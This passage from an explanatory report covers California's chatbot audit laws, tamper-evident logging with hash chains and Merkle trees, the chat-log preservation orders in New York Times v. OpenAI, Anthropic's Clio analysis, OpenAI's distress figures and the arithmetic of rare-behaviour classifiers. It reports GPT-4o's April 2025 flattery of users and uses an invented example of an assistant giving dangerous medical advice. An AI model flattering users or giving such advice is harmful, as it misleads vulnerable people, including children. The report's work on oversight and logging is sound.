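First audits are due by the same day that registration becomes compulsory, so auditors will do most of that work in 2028, before they have to register. AB 1405's rules bind only registered auditors. If an unregistered firm carried out a first audit, the only statutory rule on its independence would be the word "independent" in SB 1119's definition. An executive order of 18 September 2026 may reduce this problem by opening the register early. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) gives the new deadline for opening it as 1 May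 2027 in one place and 1 December 2027 in another. On either date, an auditor could register in time for the first audits, but nothing in AB 1405 would require it to. It is therefore worth checking whether the firm behind a 2028 audit had registered.

SB 813, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1405, adds a system of voluntary audits. The state will designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no company has to hire one or undergo an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Only SB 1119 requires audits for companion chatbots.

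### How far an audit of controls reaches what the chatbot says

SB 1119 defines a child safety audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that the operator needs to comply with the law. AB 1405 and SB 813 define AI audits in almost the same words. These definitions are narrower than the description in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, which says SB 813 creates audits that can assess AI systems for compliance with state law and could suggest that the auditor examines the chatbot's behaviour directly. An earlier draft of SB 813 gave more weight to results. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, that draft included an "advanced safety standard" for systems that achieve "demonstrable outcomes", which the enacted text does not contain.

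A control is a measure a company takes to make sure something does or does not happen. Suppose a chatbot's operator has a written policy against flattering children. It runs 500 test prompts before each release, finds that 2% of the replies are too flattering, adds an instruction to the system prompt, and records all of this. An auditor can confirm that the policy exists, that staff ran the tests, and that someone acted on the results. But if the prompts were all single questions, and the chatbot becomes too flattering only after an hour of conversation, the auditor could confirm every step and still miss the problem.

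Some of the wording does give the auditor a reason to examine the chatbot's replies. The report must describe whether the operator has adopted and "adhered to" its policies, document the tests of whether the operator's protections work, and describe any material deviations from the law. A demanding auditor could reasonably conclude that judging these things requires testing the chatbot or reading a sample of conversations.

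The law doesn't expressly require the auditor to do either. She is entitled to all the documentation she reasonably needs, and she could argue that this includes stored conversations, especially those the operator must preserve. The operator could reply that conversations are user data rather than documentation. In any case, the operator may restrict how she works, for example by making her read material on its premises or limiting her notes. An auditor who relies entirely on the operator's own test results can probably still meet the law's minimum.

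The most useful question about such an audit is therefore how the auditor checked that the controls worked. The audit may contain evidence about what the chatbot says to children if the auditor sampled real conversations. Policies and test summaries are evidence of how the company is run, which is useful but does not establish how the chatbot behaves.

### Who reads the audit

The auditor gives the report to the operator, which controls most of what happens next. Within 30 business days, the operator must send the Attorney General a summary and a responsible officer's statement, not made under penalty of perjury, that the summary is accurate. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the operator must publish a high-level summary on its website.

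If an operator receives its first report on 20 December 2028, the Attorney General will have a summary by early February 2029, and the public will have one by 20 March. OpenAI's first audit under the EU's Digital Services Act should appear about a year earlier, although that law covers different risks.

The summary for the Attorney General must cover the operator's policies, its protections and how it tested them, any material deviations, and its internal controls. It does not have to include the limitations that AB 1405 requires in the full report. If the operator refused to let the auditor read conversations, the auditor should record the refusal, but the operator may leave it out of both summaries.

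The Attorney General receives a summary of the audit but must request the full report, and can do so only "for cause", which the law does not define. The operator has 30 business days to provide the report and may redact trade secrets and private information. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the law's authors, states that audit findings go to the Attorney General, but only the summary goes without a request. The Attorney General must keep the full report confidential but may use it to enforce the law. The confidentiality rule refers only to the report, so a journalist could reasonably try a public-records request for the summary, which should be more detailed than the version on the operator's website.

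The operator must keep the full report, and the documents the auditor needed, for as long as the chatbot is in use plus five years. If it releases a chatbot in 2028 and withdraws it in June 2031, it must keep these records until June 2036. Most of the conversations may be gone long before then.

Until 2032, the audit duty does not apply to an operator whose gross revenue in the previous calendar year was below $500 million. The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, so OpenAI, Google and Meta are far above it, but many operators of specialist companion apps are probably below it. Children's most intimate conversations with AI may take place on those apps, yet their operators can go without an outside audit for three years longer than the operator of a general assistant. They must still do the risk assessment and preserve conversations.

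Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of Adam's Law and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who is harmed, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, the default settings and the limits on what the chatbot says. Only prosecutors can bring a case over a missing audit or a deleted conversation.

### A possible challenge in court

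The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argues in *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that Adam's Law violates the First Amendment. It objects that nobody can say where praise becomes excessive, and that operators will suppress lawful speech to stay safe. The group relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

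The objection is stronger against the limits on praise and claims of special understanding than against the crisis protocol. It is also a practical problem for auditors, because the law does not define excessive praise in measurable terms, and without such a standard they cannot tell whether a control against it works.

The technology companies have so far sued over a different law, AB 1709, which limits social-media features for under-16s. Google, Meta and TikTok filed that suit against California in November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026). If a court struck down the limits in Adam's Law on what chatbots may say, the rest of the law could survive because its provisions are severable, but the audits would have less to examine.

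### Illinois and the federal government

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028 that concern catastrophic risk from the most powerful models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on such models, gives an idea of the scale legislators have in mind, which is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to harm herself, or one that flattered millions of people, would fall far below that threshold. A company can therefore truthfully advertise an independent yearly safety audit that never looked at how its assistant talks to users.

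The nearest federal counterpart is a set of orders issued in September 2025 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. The orders required Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study even if it does not suspect a violation. The questions covered how the companies test for harm to users before and after release, how they make money from engagement, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

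The FTC can require answers that no outside tester could obtain, such as how a company monitors real conversations. But the orders require information about existing practices and do not create a continuing duty to keep logs or hire an auditor. The public will see only what the FTC decides to publish.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it as a voluntary accord to "self-police". The law firm WilmerHale wrote in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) that the White House meeting illustrated the tension between a federal preference for self-regulation and California's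 laws.

The accord gives users no right to see an audit, and no regulator can fine a company just for ignoring the accord. It may still help an investigator, who can ask each company whom it hired, what criteria the auditor used, and whether the audit covered the consumer product. The FTC could also treat a false public claim about an audit as deceptive, as it has with other broken promises to consumers.

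### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public in China through text, images, audio or video.

The draft required providers to tell users they were talking to an AI and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide, a person had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users had to carry out a security assessment and submit it to the provincial regulator. As with Adam's Law, the final text may differ from the draft, so an investigator should check each provision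 before relying on it.

The draft also required providers to keep network logs in line with existing law, and China's Cybersecurity Law sets a minimum of six months. These logs record the operation and security of a network and do not necessarily contain the text of a conversation.

The Chinese draft gave the state a larger role than California does. A provincial regulator would receive the assessment itself, whereas California's Attorney General starts with the operator's summary. The human takeover would also make conversations less private, because a member of staff would have to read a suicidal user's exchange and reply. In California, an operator can respond to a suicidal message automatically, without anyone reading it.

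The table lists the main duties for consumer chatbots in both countries, with the voluntary accord for comparison.

| Duty | Who owes it | Date | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is an AI, and suicide protocol (SB 243) | Operators of companion chatbots | Since January 2026 | Users; the public can read the protocol's details |
| Yearly report on crisis referrals (SB 243) | Operators of companion chatbots | From 1 July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data |
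| Risk assessment before release (SB 1119) | Operators that admit under-18s | From 1 July 2027 | The operator, and later its auditor |
| Preserving conversations that show self-harm risk (SB 1119) | Operators that admit under-18s | From 1 July 2027, for at least three years | The operator; a parent on request or a court may obtain them |
| Child safety audit (SB 1119) | Operators that admit under-18s; those below $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032 | By 1 January 2029, then every two years | Attorney General: a summary, and the full report for cause. Public: a high-level summary |
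| Registration (AB 1405) | AI auditors | Compulsory from 1 January 2029 | The public, through a register |
| Yearly audit on catastrophic risk (Illinois SB 315) | Developers of the most powerful models | From 2028 | Not a source on private conversations |
| Answers to the FTC's orders | Seven named companies | Ordered in September 2025 | The FTC, which may publish findings |
| Controls and external auditor (White House accord) | Six companies, voluntarily | Signed 29 September 2026 | Whoever the company chooses |
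| Security assessment (China, as drafted) | Large human-like AI services | Rules in force since 15 July 2026 | The provincial regulator |

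## Building a log that an auditor can rely on

From July 2027 California will make operators preserve some conversations with children for three years, and from December 2027 the EU will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for six months. Neither rule lists what a log of a conversation must contain. An auditor needs a log that still exists when she asks for it and has enough detail to work out why the assistant gave a particular reply. She also needs some reason to believe that nobody has edited it.

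### What one entry has to hold

Suppose the woman in the earlier example, who asks whether she can stop a medicine that makes her tired, is taking a beta blocker, which can be dangerous to stop suddenly. The assistant tells her that she can stop if she feels well. Months later, an auditor wants to know why it gave that answer. The table shows an invented log entry for the reply and, for each field, a question that nobody could answer if the operator had not recorded it.

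| Field | Invented entry | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 March 2028, 22:14:09 UTC; ninth reply in the chat | Did she ask before or after the operator changed the system prompt? |
| Model and configuration | Build of 6 March; router chose the fast model; randomness setting 0.7 | Which model answered, and did the fault end when the operator replaced it? |
| System prompt | Version 118, full text on file | Had the operator told the model to be more encouraging that week? |
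| Memory and retrieved text | Memory: "dislikes being told to see a doctor". Retrieved: page 2 of a leaflet she uploaded in January | Did the model have the leaflet's warning in front of it? |
| Tool calls and results | Web search at 22:14:08; three results, text stored | Did the advice come from a web page, and did the assistant search at all? |
| Filter scores | Medical harm 0.62; threshold 0.70; no action | Did the filter miss the danger, or did the operator set the threshold too high? |
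| Reply as displayed | "You can stop if you feel well." At 22:14:17, a line added: "Ask your pharmacist first." App closed at 22:14:15 | Did she see the warning? |

She did not see it because she had closed the app two seconds earlier. A log that recorded only the final text would make the assistant look careful.

A log entry that lists the system prompt as "version 118" is useful only as long as the operator keeps the text of that version. The operator can store each system prompt once and link to it from every entry that used it, which takes little storage. It should do the same for filter settings and retrieved passages, since a web page may change before anyone reviews the log.

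The operator also has to log the reply, because most models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time. With the inputs on file, an auditor can still rerun the case a hundred times to see whether the dangerous advice is a systematic fault that recurs in, say, 60 runs, or something rarer that recurs only once. Rerunning the case is possible only while the operator keeps a working copy of the old model.

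The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* explains how to decide what to log for high-risk systems under the AI Act. The provider defines the system's purpose, lists the situations that could create a risk or amount to a substantial modification, and identifies the events that would reveal each one. Developers then check whether existing logs capture those events, decide whether new ones are worth adding, and set the logging frequency and format.

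This approach is weak because a provider logs only what it already worries about. In April 2025 OpenAI had no check for flattery in its release process, so a log designed risk by risk would probably have had no field for it either. A complete record of the model's inputs and outputs lets an auditor look for problems that nobody had thought of, but it is also the most intrusive record an operator could keep.

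### Two unfinished standards

Engineers who want more detail than the AI Act gives are waiting for two standards. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes as a set of common requirements plus an information model (an agreed way to structure log entries). National standards bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. By June 2026 it had become a final draft, the last stage before publication (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026).

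The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it. Europe's standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC, sent out the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in May. It covers how to choose the events to log, how to reassess that choice over time, and which events point to a risk or a substantial modification. VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, adds that the draft separates changes inside the system, such as its performance or data, from changes in its users or surroundings. Smith explains that a company that follows the European standard will be presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act.

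Neither standard was final in June 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the European publication date for the international text, less than six months before the logging duty begins. A provider that waits for it will have little time to build a log. The European draft's contents list shows storage, retention, log protection and privacy all on a single page, so the draft probably leaves the method of protection to the provider. The logging duty does not cover general chatbots, so their operators can ignore both standards.

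### From a hash to a published root

An ordinary log sits on a server that the operator controls, and an employee with the right password can change it. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that Article 12 of the Act does not require a tamper-proof log, but goes too far in arguing that a log someone could silently alter has no value as evidence. Courts and auditors rely on ordinary business records every day, though those records are weakest when the company that keeps them is under suspicion.

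A tamper-evident log lets a person who does not trust the operator detect when someone has changed an entry, but it does not prevent the change. The operator can build one in four steps.

The logging system should hash each entry. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes. The same entry always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

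The operator should chain the log's hashes by computing each one from the new entry and the previous hash. If someone then alters entry 500, its hash and every later hash change. The article in Help Net Security recommends such a chain, with each entry signed using a key that the AI agent does not hold. Its author, who is developing a tool of this kind, writes that changing one entry visibly breaks the chain, which is true if the agent does the tampering. But an operator that holds both the log and the key can alter entry 500, recompute the hashes and signatures from there on, and hand over a chain that looks intact. An outsider can detect the change only if she kept a hash from entry 500 or later in the original chain.

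To connect an early entry in a hash chain of a million entries to the last hash, an auditor may need the hashes of nearly all the entries in between, or about 32 megabytes. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results for A and B together, and those for C and D together. Finally, the operator hashes these two results into a single value, the root, which depends on every entry.

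To prove that C is in the log, the operator gives the auditor C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the hash of A and B, and checks that the final hash matches the root. The proof needs two hashes for a log of four entries and one more each time the log doubles, so a log of a million entries needs about 20. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, and the proof reveals none of the other conversations.

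The operator **publishes the root** in a place it cannot later edit, for instance by filing it with a regulator every night or printing it in a newspaper. Everyone must be able to see the same root, or the operator could show one to the regulator and another to a court. If the operator keeps extending a single tree, it must also provide a similarly short proof that each new root still covers the old entries. Web browsers already rely on this design to check public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

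Suppose the woman falls ill and sues, and someone at the company changes the logged reply to "Ask your doctor before you stop." The altered entry has a new hash, so no one can prove that it belongs to the log whose root was published on the night of 10 March. The operator could refuse to produce the entry, but the auditor would know that it was withholding something.

An entry can have a correct proof and still be false. If the operator's software logged the wrong model version at the start, the tree will preserve the error. Checking that the named model produced the reply requires other methods, such as hardware attestation, which a later section covers.

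### Events that nobody logged

An auditor cannot use the tree to detect an event that the operator never logged. If the operator's software skips a reply, by design or because of a bug, the remaining entries still hash to a valid root. Numbering the entries does not help, because the operator assigns the numbers after deciding what to log.

Someone outside the company therefore needs evidence that the event happened. With each reply, the app could give the user a receipt containing the hash of the log entry, the time, and the operator's digitally signed promise to include the entry in the next published tree. Her phone would store the receipt with her copy of the conversation. Later she, or an auditor with her permission, could ask the operator for the 640-byte proof that the entry is in the tree. If the operator could not supply it, the signed receipt would show that it had broken its promise.

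An auditor can check a random sample of receipts instead of every one. Suppose the operator has omitted 0.1% of entries, or 1,000 in a log of a million, and she checks 3,000 receipts chosen at random. Each has a 99.9% chance of passing. The chance that all of them pass is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. With 300 receipts, that chance falls to 26%. If the operator omitted only one entry in 10,000, she would need to check about 30,000 receipts for the same 95% chance.

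This calculation assumes that the receipts are a fair sample of all replies. Fifty volunteers with 60 receipts each would supply 3,000, but if the operator leaves out whole accounts, the auditor has checked only 50 accounts. She will also miss a bug that skips voice conversations if the voice mode issues no receipts. An operator could hide certain replies by not sending receipts for them, so the phone should warn the user when a receipt fails to arrive. Neither the AI Act nor Adam's Law requires an operator to issue receipts or publish a root.

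An operator can keep a permanent log and still honor a user's right to delete her chats, because the tree needs only the hashes. The operator can store the text separately with a long random number, and hash the two together. If it hashed the text alone, anyone with the log could test guesses at a short message by hashing them and looking for a match. When the user deletes the chat, the operator erases both the text and the number. The hash stays in the tree, so the proofs still work, and an auditor can count the entries whose text is gone, though she can't read them.

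### The preservation order in New York Times v. OpenAI

Deciding how long to keep the text is harder, and a copyright case has tested that decision at the scale of ChatGPT. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied Times articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. The newspaper and the publishers who later joined the case wanted logs of real conversations as evidence of what ChatGPT reproduced, but OpenAI was deleting some of them.

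In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether the company could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. OpenAI replied that users had made these requests and that many privacy laws protected them. By May it had still not said whether it would set the chats aside without an order. On 13 May, her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that a user or a privacy law required it to delete.

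Pressing "delete" now removed a chat from the user's screen but from almost nowhere else. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* reported that the order also covered API data and that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called it an overreach.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats lasted four and a half months. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the court approved a deal in October 2025 ending that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) adds that the company also agreed to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts. A chat that an American user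 deleted in June 2025 should therefore still be in OpenAI's segregated store, unless a later order has released it, but OpenAI need not still hold one that a French user deleted that month. A chat that either user deleted in November should have disappeared within 30 days, barring OpenAI's usual exceptions.

### Twenty million conversations, and 88 million more

The publishers then asked to see logs, initially of 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million, which Wang ordered OpenAI to produce. OpenAI (2025) objected that producing so many would break the rule that discovery must be proportionate to the case. It offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI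 Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). OpenAI says it has complied, after removing or masking personal information and restricting how the publishers can copy the data.

Those 20 million conversations poorly represent private use. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that they date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude temporary chats, deleted chats and those of Enterprise customers. People probably delete their most sensitive conversations more often than mundane ones. The sample also included none of the deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep in 2025, although keeping them seriously damaged its users' trust.

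In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further stores of 78 million and 10 million logs, in a ruling quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs mattered because they predated OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Later logs could not show how the product had behaved without the filter.

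The two sides now dispute whether the record is sound. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026), who include The New York Times and the Daily News, asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and that some deletions continued after the May 2025 order. They also allege that it replaced millions of the logs they had requested with others, and blacked out so much of the rest that the sample was unusable. In May 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no means of searching a large set of logs for specific content, and the publishers say that its own witness contradicted this in April 2026. The key testimony is redacted in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders cannot judge how direct the contradiction is.

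The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the full logs would have shown substantial copying. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). The company filed its opposition on 14 August. In it, OpenAI denies that it violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). The motion appears to be undecided. OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists several rulings in the company's favour but none on sanctions.

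A tamper-evident log would have settled part of this argument quickly. If OpenAI had published roots from the start, the publishers could have picked entry numbers at random and checked that they received exactly those entries. They could also have counted the entries whose text was gone, but they could not have learned from the roots when OpenAI erased it. But hashing would not have made compressed logs searchable or settled how much OpenAI should redact.

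### What the operators keep

Where no such order applies, the operator sets how long a conversation is kept. The table gives the main terms published for three assistants in 2025. Operators change these terms often, so an auditor should save a dated copy of those in force during the period she is examining.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats | Temporary mode | Exceptions that last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
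| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Security or legal needs; chats already separated from the account |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if she allows training on them | About 30 days | Flagged chats for up to two years, and their classifier scores for up to seven |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 or 36, or switch automatic deletion off | 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |

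"Temporary" conversations are kept for three days at one company and about a month at others. A family that learned of a troubling temporary Gemini conversation a week later might find nothing, while a temporary ChatGPT conversation might still exist. Under Claude's terms, after two years Anthropic may still hold a score that marks a conversation as dangerous but no longer hold the conversation itself. An auditor could count such scores but could not check whether the classifier was right.

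OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero retention to approved business customers who use their models through the API. Under this arrangement, the company does not store prompts and replies once the model has answered. People who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps cannot choose it, but they may still be affected, because a companion app can run on another company's model under such an agreement. The model's maker then has no record of what the model told the app's users, and the app's operator holds the only copy, if it kept one. A preservation order, which can stop a company from deleting a log, does not help much when the company never made one. OpenAI said in June 2025 that Wang's order did not affect its zero-retention customers.

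### Privacy, accountability and the user's own copy

The case against long retention is that stored conversations can reach people the user never had in mind. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a divorce in 2023 would not have expected a newspaper's lawyers to receive the exchange, even with the names removed. OpenAI says Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in a lawsuit of its own. American courts have also given such chats little protection. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes *United States v. Heppner*, a February 2026 ruling that documents a defendant had created with a public AI tool were not privileged, even though he later gave them to his lawyer. One reason was that the tool's privacy policy allowed the company to collect and use what he typed.

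Staff and contractors who can read the logs are also a privacy risk. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action by two users who allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The allegation is unproven, but erasing a conversation prevents anyone from reading it later. If people expect their conversations to be read, some will stop asking about medicines, which will also make the assistant's answers to such questions harder to study.

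The case for keeping conversations is that harm often comes to light late. Parents may discover months after a child's death that she had been talking to a chatbot, and if the operator deletes conversations within 30 days, the record will be gone by then. Deletion also suits the operator, because a log of what the assistant said documents the operator's own conduct. When OpenAI defends its users' right to delete, it is also defending its own interest. The privacy argument can still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason not to let the operator alone decide which conversations are kept.

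Much of the conflict is over the text. The operator could delete it early and keep only the versions and filter decisions, which an auditor could still use to identify the users who had received a faulty update. The user could keep her own copy of the text. With a receipt, she could show years later that it matches what the operator originally logged, even if the operator has since deleted its copy. Each user would then decide whether to keep the evidence, and a newspaper's lawyers would have no central store of text to demand.

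This helps a user who was harmed and wants to prove it, but not people whom the user harmed. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian news report, mentions that British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, accusing the company of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. A court that hears such a claim needs to know what the attacker typed, how the assistant replied and whether a filter flagged it. An attacker has good reason to delete his copy, so the operator's log may be the only one left.

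## Measuring behaviour from stored conversations

With a good log, an auditor can work out why the assistant told one woman that she could stop her heart medicine. To find out how often it gives such advice, operators use AI models to read the conversations, because no team of people could read enough of them on a large service. Outsiders usually see only the resulting figures, or smaller sets of conversations that users donated or a court obtained.

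### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-step system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the chats.

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details. The woman's chat might become "asks whether it is safe to stop a prescribed medicine".
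2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm called k-means groups the summaries whose numbers lie close together.
3. Clio discards any group, or cluster, that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
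5. Claude checks each description and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
6. Claude arranges the clusters from broad to narrow, so that an analyst can start at "health" and work down to questions about stopping medicines.

The analyst sees the size and description of each cluster but cannot normally open the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the analysis costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, so cost is a weak reason for an operator never to have done it.

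The question asked in the first step determines what an analyst can learn from the clusters. If Claude summarises only what users wanted, the clusters will describe the users and not show faults in the replies. If OpenAI had summarised its GPT-4o traffic from April 2025 this way, it would have learned what people were discussing but missed the model's flattery. An analyst can instead ask what the assistant did, for instance whether it praised the user's plan.

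The minimum cluster size protects privacy but hides rare behaviour. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines in 0.04% of conversations. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 40 cases, too few to meet that minimum, so Clio would discard the cluster. A sample of a million would contain about 400, which could appear in the output if the algorithm grouped them together. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

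Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check when it uses Clio to investigate abuse. It can then trace results back to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff can see those results. In one investigation, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed.

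### Anthropic's tests of Clio

Anthropic's reviewers compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries of them and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where Claude left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. That bias helps investigators looking for harm but could distort a count of what people usually discuss.

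The researchers also tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, on 20 known topics. It assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second invented set, about harmful subjects such as drug manufacture, it assigned 84% correctly. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that part of the drop came from Claude's reluctance to discuss such subjects, which made both the invented conversations and the summaries worse.

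These scores measure how well Clio sorts conversations by topic. A 6% error rate has little effect on the finding that web and mobile development accounts for over 10% of conversations, but it would be too high for a reliable estimate of something that happens in one conversation in a thousand.

Anthropic ran an automated privacy check on 5,000 real conversations. The check found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. The checker was a model that had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples.

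Anthropic's published results cover only people who use the Claude app on free and individual paid plans. They exclude companion apps that run on Claude through the API, even when the conversations there are intimate.

### What OpenAI published about distress

Operators have since used automated analysis to publish figures on sensitive conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", a category that includes emotional support, advice and companionship. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the most detailed figures on crises.

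| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week whose conversations explicitly indicate that they may be planning or intending suicide.

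The two columns measure slightly different things. For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Adding up the rows would count some users more than once, because they appear in more than one row. The figures also cover only a single week, so if different people are in crisis each week, the share of users over a year will be much higher than 0.15%.

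The percentages in the table describe users. For ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of undesirable responses in recent traffic by 65% for both mental-health emergencies and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates before or after the update. A 65% cut could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and with more than a million people in crisis each week, the difference between those two outcomes is large.

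OpenAI published absolute scores for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide. The new model complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of them, and the previous model in 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The new model's 9% error rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of suicidal users who get a bad answer.

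### A rare behaviour and an imperfect classifier

OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures. The reason is arithmetic, and it applies to any rare behaviour.

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of conversations containing a behaviour that it flags, and its specificity is the share of conversations without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a company runs a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity on a million conversations, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, contain the behaviour. The classifier flags 900 of those. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. Only about one in twelve of the 10,890 flagged conversations contains the behaviour. If the company published the raw count, it would report a rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

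If the company knows both error rates, it can correct the count with a formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%.

The formula works only if the company knows the specificity very precisely. Suppose the company believes the specificity is 99%, but it is really 98.9%. The classifier then flags 11,889 conversations, 10,989 of them wrongly. The company puts the flagged share, 0.01189, and its mistaken 99% into the formula and gets 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the formula gives a negative number.

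The company would have to check the classifier on about 38,000 harmless conversations to measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point. Even then, the corrected estimate could be anywhere between zero and double the true value. The harmless conversations must also resemble real traffic, because a classifier that performs well on invented chats may wrongly flag novelists' requests, song lyrics and nurses' questions about overdoses.

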